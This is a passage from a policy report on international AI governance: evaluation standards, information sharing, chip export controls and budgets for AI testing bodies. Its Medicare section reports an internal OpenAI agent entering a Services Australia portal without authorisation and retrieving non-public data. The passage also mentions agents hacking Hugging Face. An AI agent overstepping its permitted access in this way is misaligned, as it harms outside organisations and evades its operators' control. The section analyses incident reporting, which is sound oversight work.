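Members came to agree on some of these lessons. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports agreement that evaluators should disclose their methods, estimate uncertainty, check transcripts for faults and consider different languages and cultures. AISI says the guidance members completed in 2026 covers the settings used to run a model and the criteria for scoring it. Members still disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and they had not settled whether every test needs a risk model, an explicit theory of how the thing being measured could lead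 to real harm.

That last dispute matters because it affects what testers can tell governments. Suppose an AI model solves 45 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles. Testers with a risk model can say which attacks this makes easier and for whom, while testers without one can say only that the AI model did better than its predecessor. A government deciding whether to warn its electricity companies needs to know about the attacks, but that assessment rests on more guesses, and allies may guess differently.

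### Which information is safe to share

The Network also left open what evaluators should keep to themselves. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed a simple procedure for deciding. For any information that would be useful to others, an institute asks whether it contains a company's trade secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network. If either is yes, it withholds the information for now, though it might still share it with a single trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case.

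| Decision | Information | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for tests and risk management; testing software; definitions of an incident; lessons on running an institute | Members avoid repeating work, and a thief would gain little |
| Decide case by case | Early research results; capability forecasts; detailed test methods; test results on released models | Others can check the work, but so can someone planning an attack |
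| Withhold from the Network | Unreleased models and test results on them; model weights; detailed reports of cyber break-ins at AI companies | A leak could help rivals or thieves, and companies might stop cooperating |

Test methods are the hardest items to share, because a method for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities also shows how to misuse it. Results can be risky even without the method, because a hostile laboratory can learn from them which lines of research are worth pursuing. According to AISI's summary, Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and general method but withholding dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Secrecy also helps keep test questions out of models' training data. A high score proves little if the model was trained on the questions.

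Thurnherr also warns that sharing can make institutes' methods too similar, and that a shared strategy is harder to correct once several governments depend on it. This is a reason to share standards and software freely but leave each institute some budget for its own tests.

Under her categories, the Network would not receive results on unreleased models, which are the information allies most want. That seems right for a group of ten with no common security rules, but it means that joining the Network does not give a government early warning. A result moves from the bottom row to the middle one when the model goes on sale, so members could at least agree to exchange results automatically on launch day. But some dangerous models never go on sale. Companies use them internally for months, and agents built on them can do harm outside the company.

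### The companies' own agreement

AI companies face the same problem with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers flaws such as new jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement took about a year to prepare, partly because competing companies needed legal protection before exchanging such information.

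The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company that receives information may use it only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or detecting intruders. This rule restricts how a secret is used, unlike originator control, which restricts who may read it. A coalition of governments would need both, because some governments have AI companies of their own and might be tempted to pass them a competitor's secrets.

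The Frontier Model Forum says the first year brought concrete security improvements, but it gives no examples or figures. The agreement also leaves governments out, so a company that discovers a new jailbreak can warn five competitors under it without telling any public authority. The Forum is exploring how to include governments.

The Forum wants to keep this kind of exchange separate from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority after a defined event. If a warning to colleagues automatically triggered a legal duty to report, companies would give fewer warnings. This argument is sound within its limits, though the industry has an obvious interest in making it. A coalition could accept it by keeping early hints and near misses in a voluntary channel and requiring reports once an agent has entered someone else's system.

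### The Medicare breach, step by step

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent was an internal one that lacked the safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. This time it retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

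| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | Would a joint duty to report within three days have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | No |
| OpenAI knows, Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | Yes, by about 26 days |
| OpenAI's email waits in an inbox | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | Yes, if the duty named a staffed contact point |
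| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Perhaps, if the report had to include full evidence |
| News reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Only if the institute received its own copy |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew of the breach and could report it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs, a review it began after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology company. Closer monitoring of agents during tests might have caught the breach in June. A joint body could also require companies to search their old records after any serious incident, as OpenAI did voluntarily here.

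A deadline would have helped most in the following 29 days. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. Under a three-day deadline, Australia would have known by 15 August, ten days before it hosted the Five Eyes ministers in Sydney. Instead, the ministers discussed AI and national security while the Australian government did not know about the breach. The portal also stayed online with a flaw that, according to OpenAI, an intruder could use without an account or password.

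Companies object that early reports are often wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warned in May against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause and measured the damage. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and said the company would support mandatory reporting. A duty to report in stages can satisfy both positions. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, for example, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month after that.

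An Australian law could have set the same deadline without an international body, and the breach has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. For an intrusion in a single country, a joint reporting duty would add little to a good national one. It would help more if an agent entered systems in five countries, because the company could file one report in one format instead of working out five sets of definitions and deadlines. The joint body could also notice that incidents at different companies had a common cause. An emergency contact line between governments, such as the one the United States and China agreed in September, does not do this unless somebody has a duty to use it.

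Australian administration took up most of the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the email in a daily sweep. They then needed a weekend and two working days to confirm the flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, heard about it at 5.26 p.m. on 15 September, and the portal went offline about half an hour later. On 17 September the directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September. A joint duty could shorten this stage by naming a round-the-clock contact point and requiring the company to make an engineer available within a day.

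Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, after a minister's adviser had asked whether anyone had involved the institute. A joint body that copied each notice to the affected country's institute would have made that question unnecessary, but it could not have made ministers' offices move faster on an incident that officials had rated "low impact".

The rating makes it unclear whether a joint reporting duty would have applied. If companies had to report only deaths, serious damage or stolen personal records, OpenAI could have argued that the Medicare breach did not qualify. If they had to report every unauthorised action by an agent, the joint body might receive more trivial cases than it could handle, which is the Frontier Model Forum's main worry about broad definitions. A workable middle option is to require a report whenever an agent enters an outside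 organisation's system without authorisation. The company can see this in its own records, whereas the harm often becomes clear only after the victim has investigated.

The duty would also need to set who is notified first and, separately, when the public is told. A notice that describes an unfixed flaw is useful to attackers, so the affected government should receive the details first, and other members should receive only a general warning until engineers have fixed the flaw. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to make nothing public about the breach "without mutual agreement". A short silence can be justified while a system is still vulnerable, but silence with no end date lets a company and a government spare each other embarrassment. A fixed date for a public summary, perhaps 30 days after the repair, would prevent that.

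## Chips and supply chains as a condition of membership

A government that makes its companies report incidents or open their models to testers may want something in return. The few states that control the supply of advanced AI chips could provide that incentive by selling only to countries that accept agreed safeguards on AI. No group of states has yet set up such a scheme. The closest existing arrangement, the American-led Pax Silica initiative, includes most of the suppliers but does not require safeguards.

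### When chips are worth the safeguards

A rough calculation shows what the scheme depends on. Let *V* be the value to a country of the chips it wants and *C* the cost of accepting the safeguards. Let *m* be the share of those chips it can expect to get as a member, and *o* the share it can expect as an outsider. On these terms alone, it gains by joining if:

(m − o) × V > C

Suppose *V* is 100 and *C* is 20. If members get 95 per cent of the chips they want and outsiders get 10 per cent, membership is worth 85 and the country joins. If one supplier then starts selling to outsiders and they can get 80 per cent, membership is worth only 15 and the country stays out. Membership is also worth only 15 if outsiders still get 10 per cent but members can count on only 25 per cent. Suppliers therefore have to keep chips from outsiders and deliver them reliably to members.

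*V* can also fall if the country learns to make its own chips or to train good models with fewer of them. But a government may want safeguards for its own protection, in which case *C* is small and a modest offer of chips may be enough.

### Atoms for Peace and a suppliers' group for compute

Zelikow and colleagues think that choke points in the chip industry may make an "AI Compute Suppliers' Group" feasible. They sketch it briefly and don't set out how it would vote or which chips it would control. Their model is the Atoms for Peace bargain, in which the IAEA, founded in 1957, both helped countries with civilian nuclear technology and monitored them. They suggest that suppliers in the AI version might enforce safeguards through export controls on key hardware, or by constraining cloud computing and the use of insecure data centres. In a variation, AI companies would share the benefits in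 exchange for the government support they need to build much more powerful systems.

India shows how the nuclear bargain could go wrong. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The suppliers had not defined peaceful use tightly enough, and they could not take back the reactor, which ran until 2010.

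Chips give suppliers more leverage over buyers, because they go out of date within a few years and frontier AI companies have to keep buying new ones. But a promise about how chips will be used is harder to define, because the same chips can train a model for hospitals one month and a model for hackers the next.

### The Secure Chips Agreement in four phases

Belfield worked out the bargain in more detail. He modelled it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its parties to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state unless an International AI Agency had found that it complied with safeguards on frontier AI. That agency does not exist yet, so the plan starts with chip controls and adds inspections last.

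Members would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording it in a registry from manufacture to destruction. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Governments would also share some aggregated information about large data centres and cloud computing jobs on their territory.

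The next phase adds a chain of custody. If a chip goes missing, the last holder on record is responsible, which gives every company a reason to vet its buyers. Auditors would check suppliers and data centres at random. If a share *d* of the chips on a company's books is missing and auditors look for *n* of them chosen at random, their chance of discovering that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. With 5 per cent missing, a check of 60 chips would detect the loss about 95 per cent of the time. A frontier training run needs many chips, so a smuggler supplying one has to take a large share of one company's stock or deal with many companies.

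In the third phase, members would require security features on the chips themselves. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how fast it answers a signal. Makers could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a buyer cannot link thousands of them into a training cluster. A chip could also need a regularly renewed electronic certificate and slow down or stop without it. Alternatively, several parties might have to approve a large training run before the chips would start. Certificates would give suppliers leverage long after the sale. They would also give whoever issues them the "kill switch" that allied governments already fear, according to Scott and Pan. Buyers would probably find joint approval easier to accept if they were among the parties whose approval was required.

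Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase, so chips would not give states a reason to accept safety rules until then. This order has a political advantage because the earlier phases help enforce export controls that the United States and its allies already want. But governments could build the registry, the audits and the chip features, use them against smuggling, and never make access to chips depend on accepting safety rules, a risk that Belfield does not discuss at length.

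The controls would affect little ordinary trade. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The main objections he expects are that controls encourage smuggling and home-grown supply chains, divide states into haves and have-nots, and antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already do all of this, while his agreement would at least give an excluded state a way back in.

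In September 2024, Belfield could also cite assessments that smuggling was small. Another route has since become important, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries and the chips never enter China. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A registry of chip locations would not show this use, so the information about cloud computing jobs, a minor part of Belfield's opening phase, now looks like one of the most important parts of his plan.

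### How CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, coordinated Western efforts to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris from 1950 and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of controlled weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. To sell one of the more sensitive items to a communist country, a company needed a licence from its own government and the consent of every other member. European governments often suspected that the United States used its veto to help its own exporters.

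CoCom had no treaty, so members could abandon a rule they disliked. During the Korean War they adopted a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more trade with China and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most of the other members followed.

Companies could break CoCom's export controls without their governments' knowledge. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, with control units from Norway's Kongsberg. The exporters told the Japanese authorities that they were selling simpler machines, and the sale was discovered only after a whistleblower wrote to CoCom in 1985. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

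The Soviet Union also copied IBM's System/360 computers, which it could not buy, and produced them in large numbers. Soviet computing still remained years behind, so CoCom slowed Soviet progress without stopping it. The committee closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's sales. Members still need consensus to change the control lists, so Russia, which is a member, can hold up new controls on chips.

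The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, met in London the following year, and the group now has 48 members. It too works by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government issues its own licences. If a member refuses to sell an item with both civilian and military uses, it tells the others, who are supposed to consult it before selling the same thing to the same buyer. This addresses the most common kind of defection, in which a buyer refused by one supplier goes to another.

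Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have required states without recognised nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards before they can buy nuclear fuel or reactors. This is the closest precedent for making safeguards a condition of buying chips. The group's two most powerful members have each got around the rule for a partner. In 2008, after heavy lobbying by the United States, the group exempted India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan received no exemption, but China, a member since 2004, kept building reactors there, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

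Pakistan had by then built its own means of enriching uranium. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and bought parts from European companies. His network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A chip group faces the same danger if China builds its own supply chain, because China could then sell chips to states that had refused safeguards.

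Chip suppliers are less vulnerable than nuclear suppliers to a defection by one of their own. Nuclear suppliers compete to sell the same goods, so one defector can sell what the others refuse to. The chokepoint states mostly supply different inputs to the same chip. If the Netherlands defected, it could supply lithography machines but not finished Nvidia processors. The chain is weaker further down, where any country with a warehouse or data centre full of chips can resell them or rent them out. A suppliers' group therefore has to worry at least as much about its customers as about its members, and some members of Pax Silica are also customers.

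### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Seven countries signed the founding declaration on 12 December: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The number of signatories had grown to 25 by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026).

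NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the text of the Pax Silica declaration. The signatories intend to work together on supply chains from minerals to frontier models, and to coordinate how they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is a very weak form of the supplier's half of the Atoms for Peace bargain, since it sets no quantities or deadlines and does not define a trusted partner. The declaration contains no request for safeguards on AI in return.

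Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, presented it in a speech published by the Hudson Institute as part of winning the AI race, which for him includes making American-led systems "the global default". Safety was not its purpose. The 35 countries that signed the statement on AI opportunity in June 2026 committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A state that wanted to make chip sales conditional on strict safety rules would have to argue against the spirit of that statement.

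On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. It sets out what they should protect together. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, power supplies and networks on which AI supply chains depend. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department's introduction proposes five, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and the security and resilience of AI.

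The declaration does not require members to test frontier models, report incidents or admit inspectors. It mentions technology whose "misuse could pose significant risks", so the group on security and resilience could take up model testing if its members wished. But a government can sign without changing its AI safety rules or adopting any.

| Group | Goods | What a buyer has to accept | Who decides on a sale |
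|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1950–1994) | Weapons, nuclear goods, industrial goods with military uses | No general condition; exceptions case by case | The seller's government, with the consent of all members for sensitive goods |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear goods and related equipment | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities, with an exemption for India | Each government, under common guidelines |
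| Secure Chips Agreement (proposed) | The most advanced AI chips, in large quantities | Safeguards on frontier AI, checked by an international agency | Each government, bound by the agency's findings |
| Pax Silica | The AI supply chain, from minerals to models | "Trusted partner" status, which the declaration does not define | Each government, under its own export rules |

The ten signatories also don't include all the major suppliers. Zelikow and colleagues identify six places that dominate the hardware supply chain outside China. Four of them signed in San Francisco, but the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines, and Taiwan, which has most leading-edge factories, did not. Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by A News.

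In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism of the initiative as non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in leaving out countries such as Canada and Mexico, though he still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. The United Arab Emirates has suggested a shared platform to verify the location, control and authorised use of advanced American chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). This would bring Pax Silica closer to a real suppliers' group. It makes sense that a buyer proposed it, because a country that Washington partly suspects of passing chips to China gains more from being able to prove otherwise than one that Washington already trusts.

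### Singapore signs and needs a licence the next day

Singapore was one of the original seven and signed again in San Francisco on Sunday 15 November. The next day the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), released a rule on advanced chips, due to take effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to send specified AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

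Under the rule, BIS will decide each licence application based on the effect on American national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States need no licence if the transactions appear in monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can.

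A separate part of the rule covers data centres everywhere, including in Pax Silica countries. Exporters need a licence if a data centre will give companies from China or about twenty other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if their owner starts renting them to such customers.

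Washington had reason to be concerned about Singapore. Megaspeed, a cloud company based there and a large customer of Nvidia, is accused of diverting restricted chips to China. The rule describes all five countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Singapore's ministries replied on 17 November that they did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' export controls, and that they were exploring with American officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Although Singapore had signed a declaration about access for trusted partners eleven months earlier, its companies still had to find out how to qualify. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that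 the crackdown could end the region's data centre boom.

Membership seems not to affect how the rule treats a country. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, needs the same licence as Malaysia, which was not among the members that The National named in June. Canada is outside the initiative, yet the requirement does not apply to it. In the earlier calculation, *m* − *o* was therefore close to zero for these chips. Signing can still be worthwhile, because Pax Silica places little burden on its members and may bring investment or a better hearing in Washington. But a government would be unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres in return for membership on these terms.

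The division of work within the US government may partly explain this. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule, according to BIS. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into tiers. The November rule formally cancels those tiers, which BIS had never enforced. It also removes a scheme for approving individual data centres in advance, although a more general scheme remains.

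Advocates of the rule can rightly say that a suppliers' group has to be able to act against a member that leaks chips, and the Secure Chips Agreement would also allow this. But under the agreement, Singapore would have known the condition when it joined, and an outside agency would have judged whether it had complied. Members of Pax Silica could get some of this benefit without a treaty. They could publish what a trusted partner must do about resale and rental, promise partners that comply either licence-free access or a decision within a fixed time, and consult a member before imposing a new control on it. The United States would probably insist on an exception for emergencies.

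The rule already contains parts of Belfield's early phases, though a single government runs them. Companies using the American exemption must report the parties, final destination, product and quantity each month, which amounts to a partial registry. Exporters must check who owns a data centre's customers, and a data centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Malaysia's trade minister said the week before the rule appeared that data centres there would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Chips evidently give the United States a great deal of influence over how other countries run their data centres. The United States has used that influence to keep computing power from China, but has not asked for any testing of the models that run on the chips.

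### China's objection to closed groupings

The day after the signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese commentary, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accused them of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said it did not mean to isolate any one country. That is hard to reconcile with the founding text, which refers to state-backed overcapacity and to networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern".

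Some exclusion is unavoidable, because a suppliers' group that sold to everyone on the same terms would give nobody a reason to accept safeguards. China also restricts supplies when it suits its interests, as it has with gallium. Its complaint about exclusion is stronger against Pax Silica than against the Secure Chips Agreement, because Pax Silica publishes no condition that an excluded state could meet. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had such a condition for its buyers and later admitted China as a member. Chinese officials might well reject a published condition for chips as unfair or intrusive, but they would then have specific terms to negotiate over.

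## Pooling money, computing power and staff

A group that controls chip exports can leave most of the work to its members' customs and licensing offices. A body that tests frontier models has to hire specialists and pay for computing time, and a coalition that builds such models also needs data centres that rival those of the largest American companies. By one estimate, the American testing office would need at least $84 million a year to do its job properly. A coalition building its own frontier models would need an estimated $500 billion over four years, about 1,500 times as much per year.

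### What a good evaluator costs

Congress gave CAISI, the American office, $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. A loan from a government technology fund raises that to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If that comparison counts the loan, Britain spends a little under $90 million a year on its institute, close to the $80 million implied by the Associated Press's ratio.

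The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the staff of Britain's AISI at roughly 100 in May. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus people in policy and operations. Its funding seems to be producing results. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

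Almost everyone who has estimated the cost of CAISI's work wants it to grow. Jay Obernolte sponsored the House bill to put the centre into statute, which provides only $20 million. FedScoop reported him as saying that the centre's real needs will be closer to $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the most expensive version, which includes computing facilities secure enough for the most dangerous tests.

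| Budget for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| House bill | $20 million |
| IFP's limited version, with basic tests and standards | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's full version | At least $84 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' version | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

IFP's full version has 184 staff. It assumes a salary of $195,200 each, multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, and adds 10 per cent for overheads. Outside contracts then add 10 per cent of the total so far, and computing adds 8 per cent:

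184 × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million

Staff therefore account for about three-quarters of the budget, and computing for less than $6 million. That may not buy enough computing. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Companies could donate computing time, as Anthropic has promised to do for the US government, but that would make the evaluator more dependent on them.

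IFP's calculation uses the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, but IFP expects senior researchers to need more. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists uncompetitive pay as one of three barriers to hiring AI specialists, along with slow procedures and low-prestige jobs. The pay gap is hard to measure because companies rarely publish what they pay. Belfield notes that much of companies' pay comes as shares, so comparing salaries alone would understate the gap. Doubling the salaries of all 184 people would add about $36 million a year, and might still not match an offer from a company whose shares are rising. Some senior people take government jobs anyway. AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

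### What members would save by sharing

Designing a good test is expensive, but a second country can use it at little extra cost. IFP expects a finished set of tests to last years before needing major updates. Its full budget includes $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards, and $27.4 million for bringing expertise into government, monitoring and testing models, and passing on the findings. These figures exclude support staff and most overheads.

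If three countries each paid for their own office of this size, they would spend 3 × $52 million, or $156 million. If they developed tests together and did everything else separately, they would spend $24.6 million + 3 × $27.4 million, or about $107 million, which is nearly a third less. Sharing a secure computing facility would save more, because each country would otherwise have to pay the $155–275 million set-up cost itself.

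The real saving would be smaller, because each government would still want a few people who could judge the joint body's work, and some tests rely on secrets that a country will not share. Members should also keep paying for some tests of their own, so that they do not all miss the same faults. A single secure facility has to be in one country, whose government could shut the others out.

Staff are harder to share than tests. A joint body could set its own pay scale outside national civil service limits, but its first recruits would probably come from the British and American institutes. If it paid more than they did without enlarging the pool of evaluators, members would be funding a body that weakened their own institutes by taking their staff. Secondments avoid this, but the staff stay on national salaries.

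Governments already pool some research money without a joint organisation. Canadian and Australian public bodies support AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Such grants don't require governments to share secrets, so they are an easy place to start. A joint fund for test development could work the same way, with each institute running the finished tests itself.

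### A frontier model built by bridge powers

Some governments need more than the ability to test other countries' models, because the owners can still withdraw them. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that a state without its own frontier AI must either depend on foreign systems or fall behind those who use them. Their memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that bridge powers (technically able states other than the United States and China) build frontier models together.

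Their economic argument is that it makes sense for countries to share the cost of training a model, because that cost is the same however many of them use it. Each country can then pay for its own use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the memo, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies.

The memo projects that the cost of the most expensive training run, $480 million in 2025, will grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. It projects that the cost of the leading computing cluster will start at $3 billion and grow by a factor of 1.9 each year.

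| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could easily afford these sums. But the sums cover one training run and one cluster, while a leading company may pay for several of each in a year, and the training figures leave out salaries. Abecassis and colleagues advise caution about the method. They also cite higher forecasts, including a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that a single run would cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

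Bridge powers start with little computing power. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in large clusters, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. The EU has committed over €20 billion to expanding its computing power, and plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Nearly all of these chips would be American designs, so the plan depends on the US government continuing to allow their sale.

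The claim about talent is weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. A Canadian who has spent twenty years in California counts towards the 87, so the figure shows that many leading researchers have ties to other countries, but not how many would move. Citations also favour people with long academic careers, who may not be the engineers a large training run needs.

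The partnership would have fewer core sites than members, so that enough good people work in one place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Appointed leaders would run the project day to day, and member states would oversee them. The memo leaves open whether members would license the models, use them through a central operator or release them publicly.

The main security benefit would be guaranteed access to the model, including for defence and public services that cannot safely rely on a foreign supplier. Abecassis and colleagues also expect members to gain military strength and more influence over international rules. They add that a multinational owner would find it harder to withhold a model from everyone else, because its members would have different interests. These benefits mostly depend on the model being close to the frontier, though even a failed project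 would leave behind trained staff and data centres.

### The plan against American spending in 2026

The memo put American companies' spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion for 2025. In 2026 the largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At that rate, roughly $76 million an hour, IFP's full annual budget for CAISI would cover a little over an hour of their spending, and the EU's €20 billion would cover less than two weeks. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach such levels "dollar for dollar".

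A new project may not have to match American spending, much of which pays for serving customers around the world. The project would not do this for some years. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a serious attempt without that expense would cost about $500 billion over four years. Some $275–300 billion of this would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and house them in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts. Another $25 billion or so would buy out promising companies such as France's Mistral. Leicht warns that his computing figures could be far off, but thinks they are of the right order of magnitude.

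His estimate for computing is more than thirteen times the memo's figure for the leading cluster in 2028. The figures measure different things, but there is also a real disagreement. Abecassis and colleagues want to bet on new methods, pointing to China's DeepSeek and to Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht replies that the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run and omit the earlier experiments and the coding agents that companies now run to speed up research. He thinks that if a cheaper method exists, a company with more computing power will probably find it first.

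Leicht's estimate is safer for a treasury to plan with, because a government that budgets for a breakthrough has no fallback if none comes. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members, and they could afford his figure of $125 billion a year, roughly half a per cent of their combined GDP. But money does not guarantee success. Leicht notes that xAI, a well-funded American developer, now rents computing power to Anthropic.

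American opposition may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual members investment or exemptions from export controls if they leave, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he added that the project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, and that Washington could restrict either. He presents the plan partly to show how much real independence would cost.

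### How CERN and Airbus divided costs and benefits

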